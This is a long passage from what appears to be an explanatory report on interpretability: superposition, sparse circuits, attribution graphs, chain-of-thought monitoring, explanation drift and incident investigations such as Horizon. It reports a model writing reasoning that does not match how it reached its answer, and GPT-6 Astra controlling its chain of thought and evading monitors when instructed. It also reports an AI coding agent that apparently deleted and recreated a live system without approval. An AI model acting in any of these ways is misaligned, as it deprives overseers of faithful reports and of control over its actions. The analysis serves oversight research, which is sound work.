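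*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. Neither type of model performed consistently better, but neural networks tended to do better with larger datasets and more inputs. Their advantage narrowed over time. The number of inputs matters for a growing system because each new data source adds more.

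GAMs can lose accuracy when the effect of one input depends on several others, because each curve shows the effect of one input alone. Adding terms for pairs of inputs helps, but makes the model harder to read. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) presents a GAM that uses every pair of inputs, which ranked in the top third of more than 30 models on 300 datasets. Such a model has 15 pairs to inspect with six inputs, and 435 with 30. Benchmarks usually label a model interpretable based on its type, without testing whether people can follow it, and the experiments on human readers give reason to doubt that they always can.

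Dimitriadis and colleagues also removed whole regions from the training data of 40 datasets and tested the models on the missing cases. Their GAM lost less accuracy than LightGBM. They chose the regions to be difficult, so the result may not reflect how a lender's applicants change over time. Still, if it holds more widely, a complex model's small advantage on familiar cases could disappear when the lender opens a branch in a new area.

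*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) defends complex models with post-hoc explanations. It turns the explanations into a predictor and measures how much accuracy is lost compared with the original model. The original model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM, and the predictor built from its explanations was nearly as accurate. This result is encouraging for explanations on average, but ProPublica's model shows that good predictions don't guarantee the right reasons.

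Since the gap varies so much, a lender has to measure it on its own data. Rudin suggests that organisations introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Her stricter proposal would ban the black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. Either rule would depend on how hard the organisation tried to build a good interpretable model, which can take more work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly keep models small took significantly longer to train.

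### Text, images and the rest of the system

Rudin's argument is much weaker for data without meaningful columns. In Breiman's handwriting data, each of the 256 inputs is the shade of one pixel, which means almost nothing alone. A single tree misread 17.1 per cent of the digits, and a neural network misread 5.1 per cent. Rudin accepts that deep learning greatly improved computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. The lender's document reader has to find an income figure in a photographed payslip, and nobody has a points table for that task. Sparse language models, which have far fewer connections than usual, are an attempt to make text models easier to inspect.

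The benchmarks also test each model on a single task with a known right answer, such as predicting whether a borrower repaid. Even if a simple model can match a complex one at predicting repayment, it may not be able to do the work of the lender's agent, which has to write to applicants and keep notes.

A system built from interpretable components is also not necessarily interpretable. Breiman would have given each tree in a random forest an A+ for interpretability, but he gave the forest an F. If the lender replaced its fraud model with a GAM that anyone can read, it would still refuse the applicant who cleared her debts with one large transfer.

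An interpretable component lets people see what it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If the model were public, they could see the omission at once. Similarly, a loan officer can see from the points table that the scorecard doesn't cover fraud, so she knows to look elsewhere for the reason when an applicant with 70 points is refused.

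## Measurements of interpretability inside neural networks as capability grows

The lender's document reader and agent both rely on language models. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain such models from their internal calculations. These researchers' measurements help show whether networks become harder to explain as they become more capable. This matters even to a lender that adds no functions, because it may replace the model behind its agent with a newer one every few months.

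### Superposition

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. A layer with 1,000 neurons therefore has a 1,000-dimensional activation space. A *feature* is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red in a photograph, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in activation space, with the activations shifting in that direction when the feature is present.

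A network would be much easier to interpret if every neuron represented one feature. Some neurons in image models come close, such as those that respond to curves, but Elhage and colleagues think single-feature neurons are rare in large language models. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One possible cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

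Suppose a layer has two neurons, so we can draw its activations as points on a page. The overlap between two feature directions is the cosine of the angle between them. If the feature "late payments" points along one neuron and the feature "new job" along the other, the angle is 90 degrees and the overlap is 0. The two features don't interfere, and each neuron has one meaning.

A third feature, "large deposit", can't be at right angles to both of the others on a flat page. The network can instead space the three directions 120 degrees apart, which gives every pair an overlap of −0.5.

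| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1 | 0 |
| New job | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Large deposit | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer can multiply each activation by the number in that feature's row and add the results. It gets these readings:

| What is true of the applicant | Late payments | New job | Large deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
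| Late payments only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Late payments and a new job | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Networks often replace negative numbers with zero, which makes the readings exactly right for an applicant with only one of the features. For an applicant with two, both features appear at half strength, and an applicant with all three looks the same as one with none. These errors are rare if the features are rare. If each feature is true of one applicant in 100, independently of the others, about three applicants in 10,000 have two or more. If each is true of half the applicants, half of all applicants have two or more.

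Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions and found that it stored more of them when each appeared less often. When the features were common, the network represented the two most important at right angles and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

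Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by about +0.31. Because this overlap is positive, replacing negative numbers with zero doesn't remove it. A network can filter out small errors like this, but according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), doing so also shrinks the readings for features that are present.

The third feature also makes the lender's first neuron harder to read. An activation of 0.5 could now mean that late payments are present at half strength, or that late payments and a new job are both present at full strength. The second neuron's activation distinguishes these cases, because it is 0 in the first and 0.87 in the second. So the layer as a whole can still contain the information even when its individual neurons no longer have clear meanings.

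Larger layers have room for far more overlap of this kind. A layer with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. But the next layer still has to recover the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that a single linear step can recover every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows nearly with the square of the number active at once, so ten times as many simultaneous features would need a layer almost 100 times as wide.

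Learning more features crowds a layer, while widening it makes room. Whether superposition makes bigger models harder to read therefore depends on which happens faster. Elhage and colleagues warn that it's very unclear how far their small networks resemble real ones.

### Single neurons in image models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the hope that larger models have enough room to give each feature its own neuron. They compared nine image-recognition models. The oldest, GoogLeNet, was almost a decade old and had 6.8 million parameters, while the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

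The researchers randomly picked about 84 units from each model. A unit is a neuron or a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. Participants recruited online saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

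People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model when the examples were real photographs. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and people scored slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy on a standard image test varied much more, from about 60 to 85 per cent. People did worse when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit, and their scores with these images seemed to decline as the models became more accurate.

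The 80 per cent figure overstates how easy the units were to understand. The two test images were the most extreme in a large collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, scores dropped sharply. With synthetic examples, scores fell almost to chance. Participants could recognise what activated a unit most, but they hadn't learned how it behaved in general. Similarly, someone who can tell the lender's best applicant from its worst may not know how the scorecard treats the people in between.

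This is good evidence that making image models bigger did not make their units easier to interpret. It is weaker evidence about the models as a whole, because superposition can spread an interpretable feature across many units, and the test measured one unit at a time. The models were also tiny by current standards, and none of them generated text.

### Language models with most connections removed

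OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent superposition during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Weights set the strength of connections between neurons, and in the sparsest models only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily share a concept with many others. The approach resembles Rudin's advice to build an interpretable model instead of explaining a black box.

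They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model had to decide whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program removed as much of the model as it could while keeping performance at a set level, fixing each removed part at its average activation. Researchers call what remains a *circuit*, and Gao and colleagues counted its connections to measure how interpretable the model was.

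The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar overall performance. When the researchers disabled only the circuit for a task, performance on that task fell severely.

The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

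Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. It estimates the list's nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because the explanation helped people predict behaviour they hadn't yet seen.

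Removing more connections made the circuits smaller but made the model worse at predicting code. However, widening a model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret. Widening spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer on average. A larger network can therefore be easier to explain if its developers use the extra neurons to keep features separate.

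Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping them interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever compete with the most capable ones.

Even a small circuit takes time to understand. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained by hand, which they had picked because they looked simple. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without already knowing which task to look at.

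*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary models. A lender couldn't run its agent on a sparse model, but researchers might be able to use one to explain the model it does run. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models to mirror an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In two early tests, they changed a feature in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, whose output changed as expected.

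### Tracing the steps in a commercial model

Researchers at Anthropic have instead developed tools for models already in use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's calculations with 30 million features, many of which people can label. For each prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output.

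One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a two-step explanation is accurate but incomplete.

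Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own rough judgement about prompts they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how much of the model people can explain. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, so each graph includes uninterpretable "error" terms for the differences.

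When the method works, a trained researcher usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, and checking it takes longer. At that rate, the lender would need at least 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 of its agent's choices, even if the method worked every time. The Dallas prompt also has only nine words, while the agent may have read several pages of bank statements.

### Words a model is ready to use

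A more recent Anthropic method produces a list of words instead of a large diagram. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this method, called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it estimates how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. The researchers average these effects over 1,000 prompts. They can then list the words that the activations at any point in a text would most promote.

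Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the experiment on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

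These words account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, but that part has a large effect on reasoning. In another experiment, with 90 questions, the researchers represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split the representation into the part that the lens could express in words and the remainder. Swapping only the first part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent when they swapped only the remainder.

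The lens can also list a word that does not affect the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, so someone relying on the list alone would have wrongly concluded that the pattern made the model continue in Spanish.

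Anthropic says in its summary of the research that these representations are not involved in most of what a language model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. The lens also covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, unless researchers extend it. Exchanges worked best for countries and poorly for small numbers. Either the model calculates with small numbers in some other way or the lens reads the wrong place. The poor results for numbers are a drawback for a lender, whose agent does much of its work with figures.

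### Chain of thought as an explanation

The agent's chain of thought is much easier to use because it is in ordinary language and people can read it without access to the model's activations, but it may have low fidelity. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote what looked like a calculation, but it had started from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it.

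In 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of evaluations that measure how much someone can learn from a chain of thought. A *monitor*, typically another language model, reads the text and tries to infer something about the model's behaviour. The evaluations fall into three types, here with examples from the loan case:

| Type of evaluation | What the monitor tries to work out | Example |
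|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the input influenced the response | Did a note saying "friend of the manager" affect the agent's recommendation? |
| Process | Whether the model took the steps needed to solve the task | Did the agent compare the payslip with the bank statement? |
| Outcome-property | Whether the final response has some property | Will the agent's letter contain a false statement? |

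*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) scores outcome-property evaluations in this way:

score = √(share of true cases the monitor catches × share of other cases it correctly clears)

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the false letters and clears 95 per cent of the accurate ones scores about 0.87. One that flags every letter scores 0 because it clears none of the accurate ones.

Intervention evaluations are harder to score because the model might have given the same response without the change. Suppose the agent recommends approval in 80 of 100 runs with the note about the manager's friend and in 50 of 100 without it. The note must account for at least 30 of the 80 approvals, or 37.5 per cent. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of approvals that the monitor attributes to the note by this minimum share, and caps the result at 1. A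 monitor that attributes 24 of the 80 approvals to the note, or 30 per cent, scores 0.8.

A monitor that attributes 30 approvals to the note scores a perfect 1, even if the agent would have recommended some of them anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes a similar criticism of one of the measures in OpenAI's evaluations, and warns that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better detection. The scores also depend on the monitor, since a better one could find more in the same text. A low score may therefore reflect a weak monitor as well as an uninformative chain of thought.

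*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites research from 2025 which found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. Developers can often make a model easier to monitor, then, by letting it write more before it answers, although the extra text costs money and takes time. DiffusionGemma is a version of Google's Gemma model that generates text by a different method. It wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma on all the monitorability evaluations, yet it was about as easy to monitor. A large change in how a model works therefore doesn't have to make its reasoning less informative.

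### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers instructed it to.

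Astra also scored lower on OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to fully explain the decline. *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (The Stack, 2026) quotes the card as saying that Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

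Nobody has yet established the cause. Forkast, a news site, attributes the decline to an architecture called recurrent depth, in which a model can repeat internal calculations before it writes anything. This could plausibly explain why less of the reasoning is written out, but OpenAI's overview doesn't mention recurrent depth. Forkast also reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent for controlling its chain of thought, up from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. More control need not mean less monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depends on what the model has to control and which evaluation researchers use.

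OpenAI says that Astra is better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But if the flagging relied partly on the chain of thought, a less informative chain of thought could itself have reduced the number of flags. In a later note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider the alignment results alongside the limits of monitoring.

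Upgrading the lender's agent to a model like Astra could make it better at its job but make its written reasoning less useful. Staff might not notice, because the text could look as sensible as before. To check, they could give the agent the same applications with and without an irrelevant note, before and after the upgrade. In the cases where the note changed the result, they could count how often the agent's chain of thought shows this. The findings would also matter to investigators who used the agent's logs if something later went wrong.

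### Are the tools catching up?

People who think the tools are catching up can point to rapid progress. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues asked people about single units in small image models. By 2026, researchers could change one unstated step in a commercial language model's reasoning and often predict the new answer. Larger models may also be better organised in some ways. Lindsey and colleagues found that features shared between human languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, so one explanation can cover the same behaviour in several languages.

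The opposite view is that capability is growing faster than researchers can explain it. Sparse models need far too much compute to replace ordinary ones, and circuit tracing gave insight into only a minority of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues expect models' mechanisms to become harder to guess as models improve. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case better tools wouldn't be enough.

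Both views could be right, because researchers may be able to explain more behaviour every year while models gain new behaviour even faster. Nobody can calculate the share that remains unexplained without a list of everything a model can do. Comparing results from different methods doesn't help much either. Anthropic's "quarter of prompts" is the share on which researchers felt they had learned something, whereas the 70 per cent for the Jacobian lens is the share of attempts to change answers to selected questions that succeeded. It is more useful to compare results from one method applied to models of different size or ability.

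| Method | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People predict what activates a unit | Nine image models | No improvement with size |
| Researchers isolate circuits in sparse models | Narrower and wider models with equally many non-zero weights | Wider models were more capable and easier to interpret |
| Researchers exchange an unstated step | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 | 54, 70 and 70 per cent success |
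| A monitor reads the chain of thought | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Substantial decline |

Only the chain-of-thought comparison shows a clear loss of interpretability. It involves two models from one company, but they are much more capable than the image models and the sparse models. It therefore probably deserves the most weight as evidence about current systems. The results for sparse models and for the Jacobian lens are better evidence that greater size doesn't always make a network harder to explain.

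OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Methods that examine activations are the obvious candidates, but they require access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents its model over the internet usually doesn't have.

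## Records of deployed systems and of incident investigations

Theorems, experiments and tests of single models can't settle whether systems in use become harder to explain. That requires following the systems for months or years, which few people have done. Researchers have replayed old data through models and counted the code comments in which programmers admit to poor work. One author has published a year of figures from a live fraud-detection system. When a system fails badly enough, investigators also have to explain what it did, and others can judge how much they managed to explain.

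### Explanations that go out of date

An explanation can go out of date even if nobody changes the system. In *data drift*, the inputs change, such as when more loan applicants hold several small loans. In *concept drift*, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, such as when late payments stop predicting default. Developers often respond by retraining the model, which may then need different explanations.

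*Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) gives an artificial example in which a model's SHAP values changed drastically as it kept learning under concept drift. This change alone doesn't make the model less explainable, because an accurate explanation has to change if the model starts to rely on different inputs. But people may keep using the old explanation, as when a loan officer who learned last year that debts matter most still assumes so after the model has changed.

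Attributions can also change for reasons unrelated to the applicants. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) compares the lists of most important inputs before and after retraining on data with added random noise. For one common attribution method, the lists began to differ sharply once the noise passed a certain level. The researchers started both training runs from the same random values, because earlier work had found that different starting values alone could change the attributions.

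*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured how quickly explanations lose fidelity. Ozechi trained an Isolation Forest on the earliest 60 per cent of a public dataset of card transactions and tested it on four later periods. This model splits the data at random and flags transactions that can be separated from the rest in a few splits. In each period, more than half of the 376 inputs had changed noticeably, but he found no significant change in how they related to fraud.

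Ozechi tested explanations by replacing the five inputs each one ranked highest with typical values and recording how much the model's score changed. If those inputs drive the score, replacing them should change it much more than replacing five inputs chosen at random. For a model that was not retrained, the average change fell from 3.5 per cent of the score in the first period to 3.2 per cent in the last, a relative decline of about 9 per cent.

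He then retrained the model on all the data up to each period and checked whether the original model's explanations still described it.

| Period | Movement with new explanations | Movement with old explanations | Movement with random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% |

The old explanations were 72 to 77 per cent as effective as new ones, and the gap didn't widen. Ozechi recommends producing new explanations after every update when people need an accurate account of current decisions.

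A bigger problem was that a letter giving five reasons would have left out most of the explanation from the start. In the first period, the top five inputs carried only about 18 per cent of the total importance, and importance was spread as widely as if 206 inputs mattered equally. Drift lowered the top five's share only slightly, to 17 per cent.

Ozechi also concludes that tracking a model's performance won't reveal a loss of fidelity. His results support this only weakly, because performance fell too. The unchanged model's F1 score, which combines the share of fraud it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, dropped from 0.27 to 0.20. Anyone watching that score would have known something was wrong, though not that the explanations were affected. He tested only one dataset, one type of model and one explanation method, and the model was not in live use.

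*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial service that monitors changes in attributions. It ranks inputs by attribution and compares their order in the training data with their order in recent use. The score, NDCG, is 1 if the order is the same and falls if important inputs move down the list. Suppose debt, late payments and income accounted for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the attribution in training. If debt and late payments then swapped places, the score would be about 0.91. The service uses a lower score as an early warning that the model may be losing accuracy. The score doesn't measure fidelity, so attributions that were misleading from the start could still score 1.

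### A year of "explainability debt"

*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) gives the most detailed account of declining explainability in a live system. An unnamed financial company used a neural network to screen 50,000 transactions a day for fraud. When auditors asked why it had refused one transaction, the company couldn't give an explanation that met the required standard. By Pathak's measure, the same was true of 23 per cent of its decisions at the time.

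He calls this share the Explainability Debt Score. Each week, he took a sample of 500 decisions and rated the explanations for each one:

quality = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

*Confidence* is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the eight most important inputs account for. *Agreement* is how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the inputs, and *stability* is how closely an explanation resembles those for similar transactions a week earlier. A decision counts as debt if no available method gives it a quality of at least 0.75. For example, confidence of 0.8, agreement of 0.6 and stability of 0.9 give a quality of 0.76, which passes. If agreement fell to 0.5, the quality would be 0.73 and the decision would count as debt.

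The formula doesn't test whether the explanation matches what the model computes or whether anyone understands it. SHAP and LIME could agree and both be wrong. Pathak's plan included monthly reviews by experts, who could have judged whether the explanations were acceptable, but he doesn't report the results of those reviews.

He reports that the debt rose by 0.8 percentage points a week. By week 26, he says, the trend pointed to the debt passing the company's limit of 25 per cent in week 50. The audit took place in week 52, and he concludes that the company could have foreseen its failure six months ahead.

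These numbers can't all be right. A straight line that rises by 0.008 a week and reaches 0.25 in week 50 has to start at:

0.25 − 50 × 0.008 = −0.15

A system's share of unexplained decisions can't be negative, but even the lowest slope in Pathak's confidence interval, 0.006, gives a starting share of −0.05. The line also gives about 6 per cent for week 26, when Pathak reports 17 per cent. The starting point of a line fitted only to recent weeks wouldn't matter, but such a line should pass close to the recent figures.

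| Week | Debt Pathak reports | Debt if it had risen by 0.8 points a week from 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 13 | 14% | 21% |
| 26 | 17% | 31% |
| 39 | 20% | 41% |
| 42 | 19% | 44% |
| 52 | 23% | 52% |

The reported debt rises by about 0.24 points a week, less than a third of the stated rate, and never reaches the 25 per cent limit. Pathak says the breach occurred in week 52, but 23 per cent is below the limit, so he seems to have counted the audit itself as a breach.

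His figures for large transactions are also inconsistent. He says that transactions above $10,000 made up 12 per cent of the total but accounted for 18 of the 23 points of debt, which would require 150 per cent of them to lack a good explanation. He reports that 62 per cent did, which would contribute only about 7 points. His weekly samples deliberately included a higher share of large transactions, but allowing for that doesn't remove the inconsistency. Large transactions would then have made up about 47 per cent of each sample, and a rate of 62 per cent among them would put the total debt above 29 per cent, not at 23.

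Pathak also writes that nobody was measuring the problem, but his methods section describes weekly measurement from the day the system went live. According to his timeline, an alarm went off in week 39 and staff restricted the system by week 42. The debt fell by a point and then rose again. If that timeline is right, the company was warned and acted on the warning, but with little success.

The debt may still have risen, as the weekly figures suggest. But the evidence comes from one system, described by one author, who has applied for a patent on parts of his framework and misstates when the relevant EU duties apply. Nobody else appears to have checked his data.

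Even if every weekly figure is correct, the case isn't evidence that added functions make systems harder to explain. Pathak attributes 67 per cent of the increase to changes in how often customers made transactions and mentions no new components. The lender's scorecard could decline in the same way without gaining any functions.

### Debt that developers admit to

Software researchers have studied far more systems, but they measure something different, called *self-admitted technical debt*. The term refers to comments in which programmers acknowledge a poor solution, such as a note to improve an algorithm later. Programmers often leave such comments, and researchers can search for them in thousands of files at once.

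*A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Liu and colleagues of seven deep-learning frameworks. Knowingly inefficient algorithms accounted for 5.6 to 20.7 per cent of the admissions of debt. Bhatia and colleagues examined 318 machine-learning projects and 318 other projects, and found that the machine-learning code most prone to debt was the code that prepares data and builds models.

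*PromptDebt* (2025) covers 93,142 Python files from projects that use language models. The main source of debt specific to these models was how developers configured prompts, the written instructions they give the models. Prompts consisting of plain instructions accounted for 37.7 per cent and prompts that include worked examples for 17.7 per cent. More than half of all admissions of debt concerned OpenAI's models, but that may only mean that many projects use them, not that they cause more debt.

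None of these studies measures whether people can explain a system. A programmer who writes "this prompt is unclear, fix later" understands at least part of the problem, but nobody will write a comment about a conflict between a prompt and an override rule if nobody knows the conflict exists. Counts of admitted debt therefore miss intellectual debt almost by definition. A team that understands its system well may also admit to more debt than one that doesn't.

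Reviews of this research mostly classify technical debt. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, identified 31 types in 60 studies. Their list is a useful guide to what to look for, but a longer list doesn't show that any one system has become worse. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026) notes that very few studies examine the debt from developers' own use of language models.

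For agents, researchers have proposed measures but have little data. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, define an agent's debt as the result of hasty choices that make it more costly than necessary to change, check, explain or control. They rate six parts of the system, including its prompts, tools and memory, from 0 to 1. The total adds up the weighted ratings and can include an extra term for pairs of problems that make each other worse:

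debt = sum of (weight × rating) + sum of (pair weight × rating × rating)

Suppose the lender rates its agent's prompts at 0.6 and its tools at 0.5, with weights of 0.2 each and a pair weight of 0.3. These two parts contribute 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.31. If the lender tidied up the tools and lowered their rating to 0.1, the contribution would fall to about 0.16, partly because unclear prompts do less damage when the tools are well defined. But managers choose the weights and ratings, and Hydari and colleagues illustrate the model with a simulated accounts department.

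They separate this debt from what they call a stochastic tax, the recurring burden of running a system whose behavior varies from run to run. Three people could ask an agent the same question and get similar answers by different routes, with different numbers of steps and tool calls. Even if the lender tidied up its prompts, it would still have to look up what the agent did in each case.

### Who wrote the code

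Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. The company has an interest in showing that its product is useful, and nobody outside it has confirmed the figure.

Engineers can understand code they didn't write, so this does not mean that Anthropic's engineers no longer understand 80 per cent of their code. People have always depended on code written by others. Programmers rarely read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their work, yet they can usually explain what their programs do. An engineer may also study a generated change until she understands it thoroughly, or forget within a year how her own code works.

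How often people accept generated code without changes does not show whether they understand it. Ginac recounts that Amazon reported in 2024 that its developers had shipped 79 per cent of one agent's automatically generated code reviews without further changes. The developers may have checked the work carefully and found nothing to correct, or they may have barely looked at it. To find out, someone would have to ask them to explain the code or predict what a change would do.

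### The Post Office's missing money

The UK Post Office's Horizon system shows that failures of explanation can occur without complex AI. Horizon was conventional accounting software, built by Fujitsu, which the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. It prosecuted about 700 people over the following years, and many more paid the supposed shortfalls out of their own savings.

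In 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by 555 claimants, that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. In one incident he described, Horizon recorded an £8,000 cash delivery to a branch four times, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

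The judge could explain this because the court obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors and its reports of individual faults, and experts for both sides examined them. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the error log. When subpostmasters tried to account for their losses, they had none of these records. They could see their own branch's transactions but not the faults other branches had reported, so each one struggled to show that the software was to blame. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

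Engineers with the right records had, or could have found, a good explanation of the double or quadruple counting. Access to those records and an employer willing to doubt its own system would have helped the subpostmasters more than simpler software.

The judgment dealt with what Horizon could do in general, and the parties settled before any court had examined each claimant's losses individually. For some branches, a local explanation of a particular shortfall may therefore never be established, even though the global explanation is. Investigators can find a fault that could have caused a loss of £3,000 in 2004 and still be unable to show that it did. The court also couldn't infer from the software what managers had known or why they kept denying the problem. A public inquiry later had to examine emails and question witnesses to find out.

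### Amazon's disputed outages

Outsiders have much less evidence about Amazon's service incidents of 2025 and 2026, with only the company's replies and news reports based on leaks. In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Four unnamed people told the Financial Times that it lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let an AI coding agent called Kiro deal with a problem by itself. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, the tools had the same permissions as a human operator and nobody else had to approve their changes.

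Amazon replied that the cause was user error (misconfigured access controls), not AI. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same mistake could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. It has since made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems.

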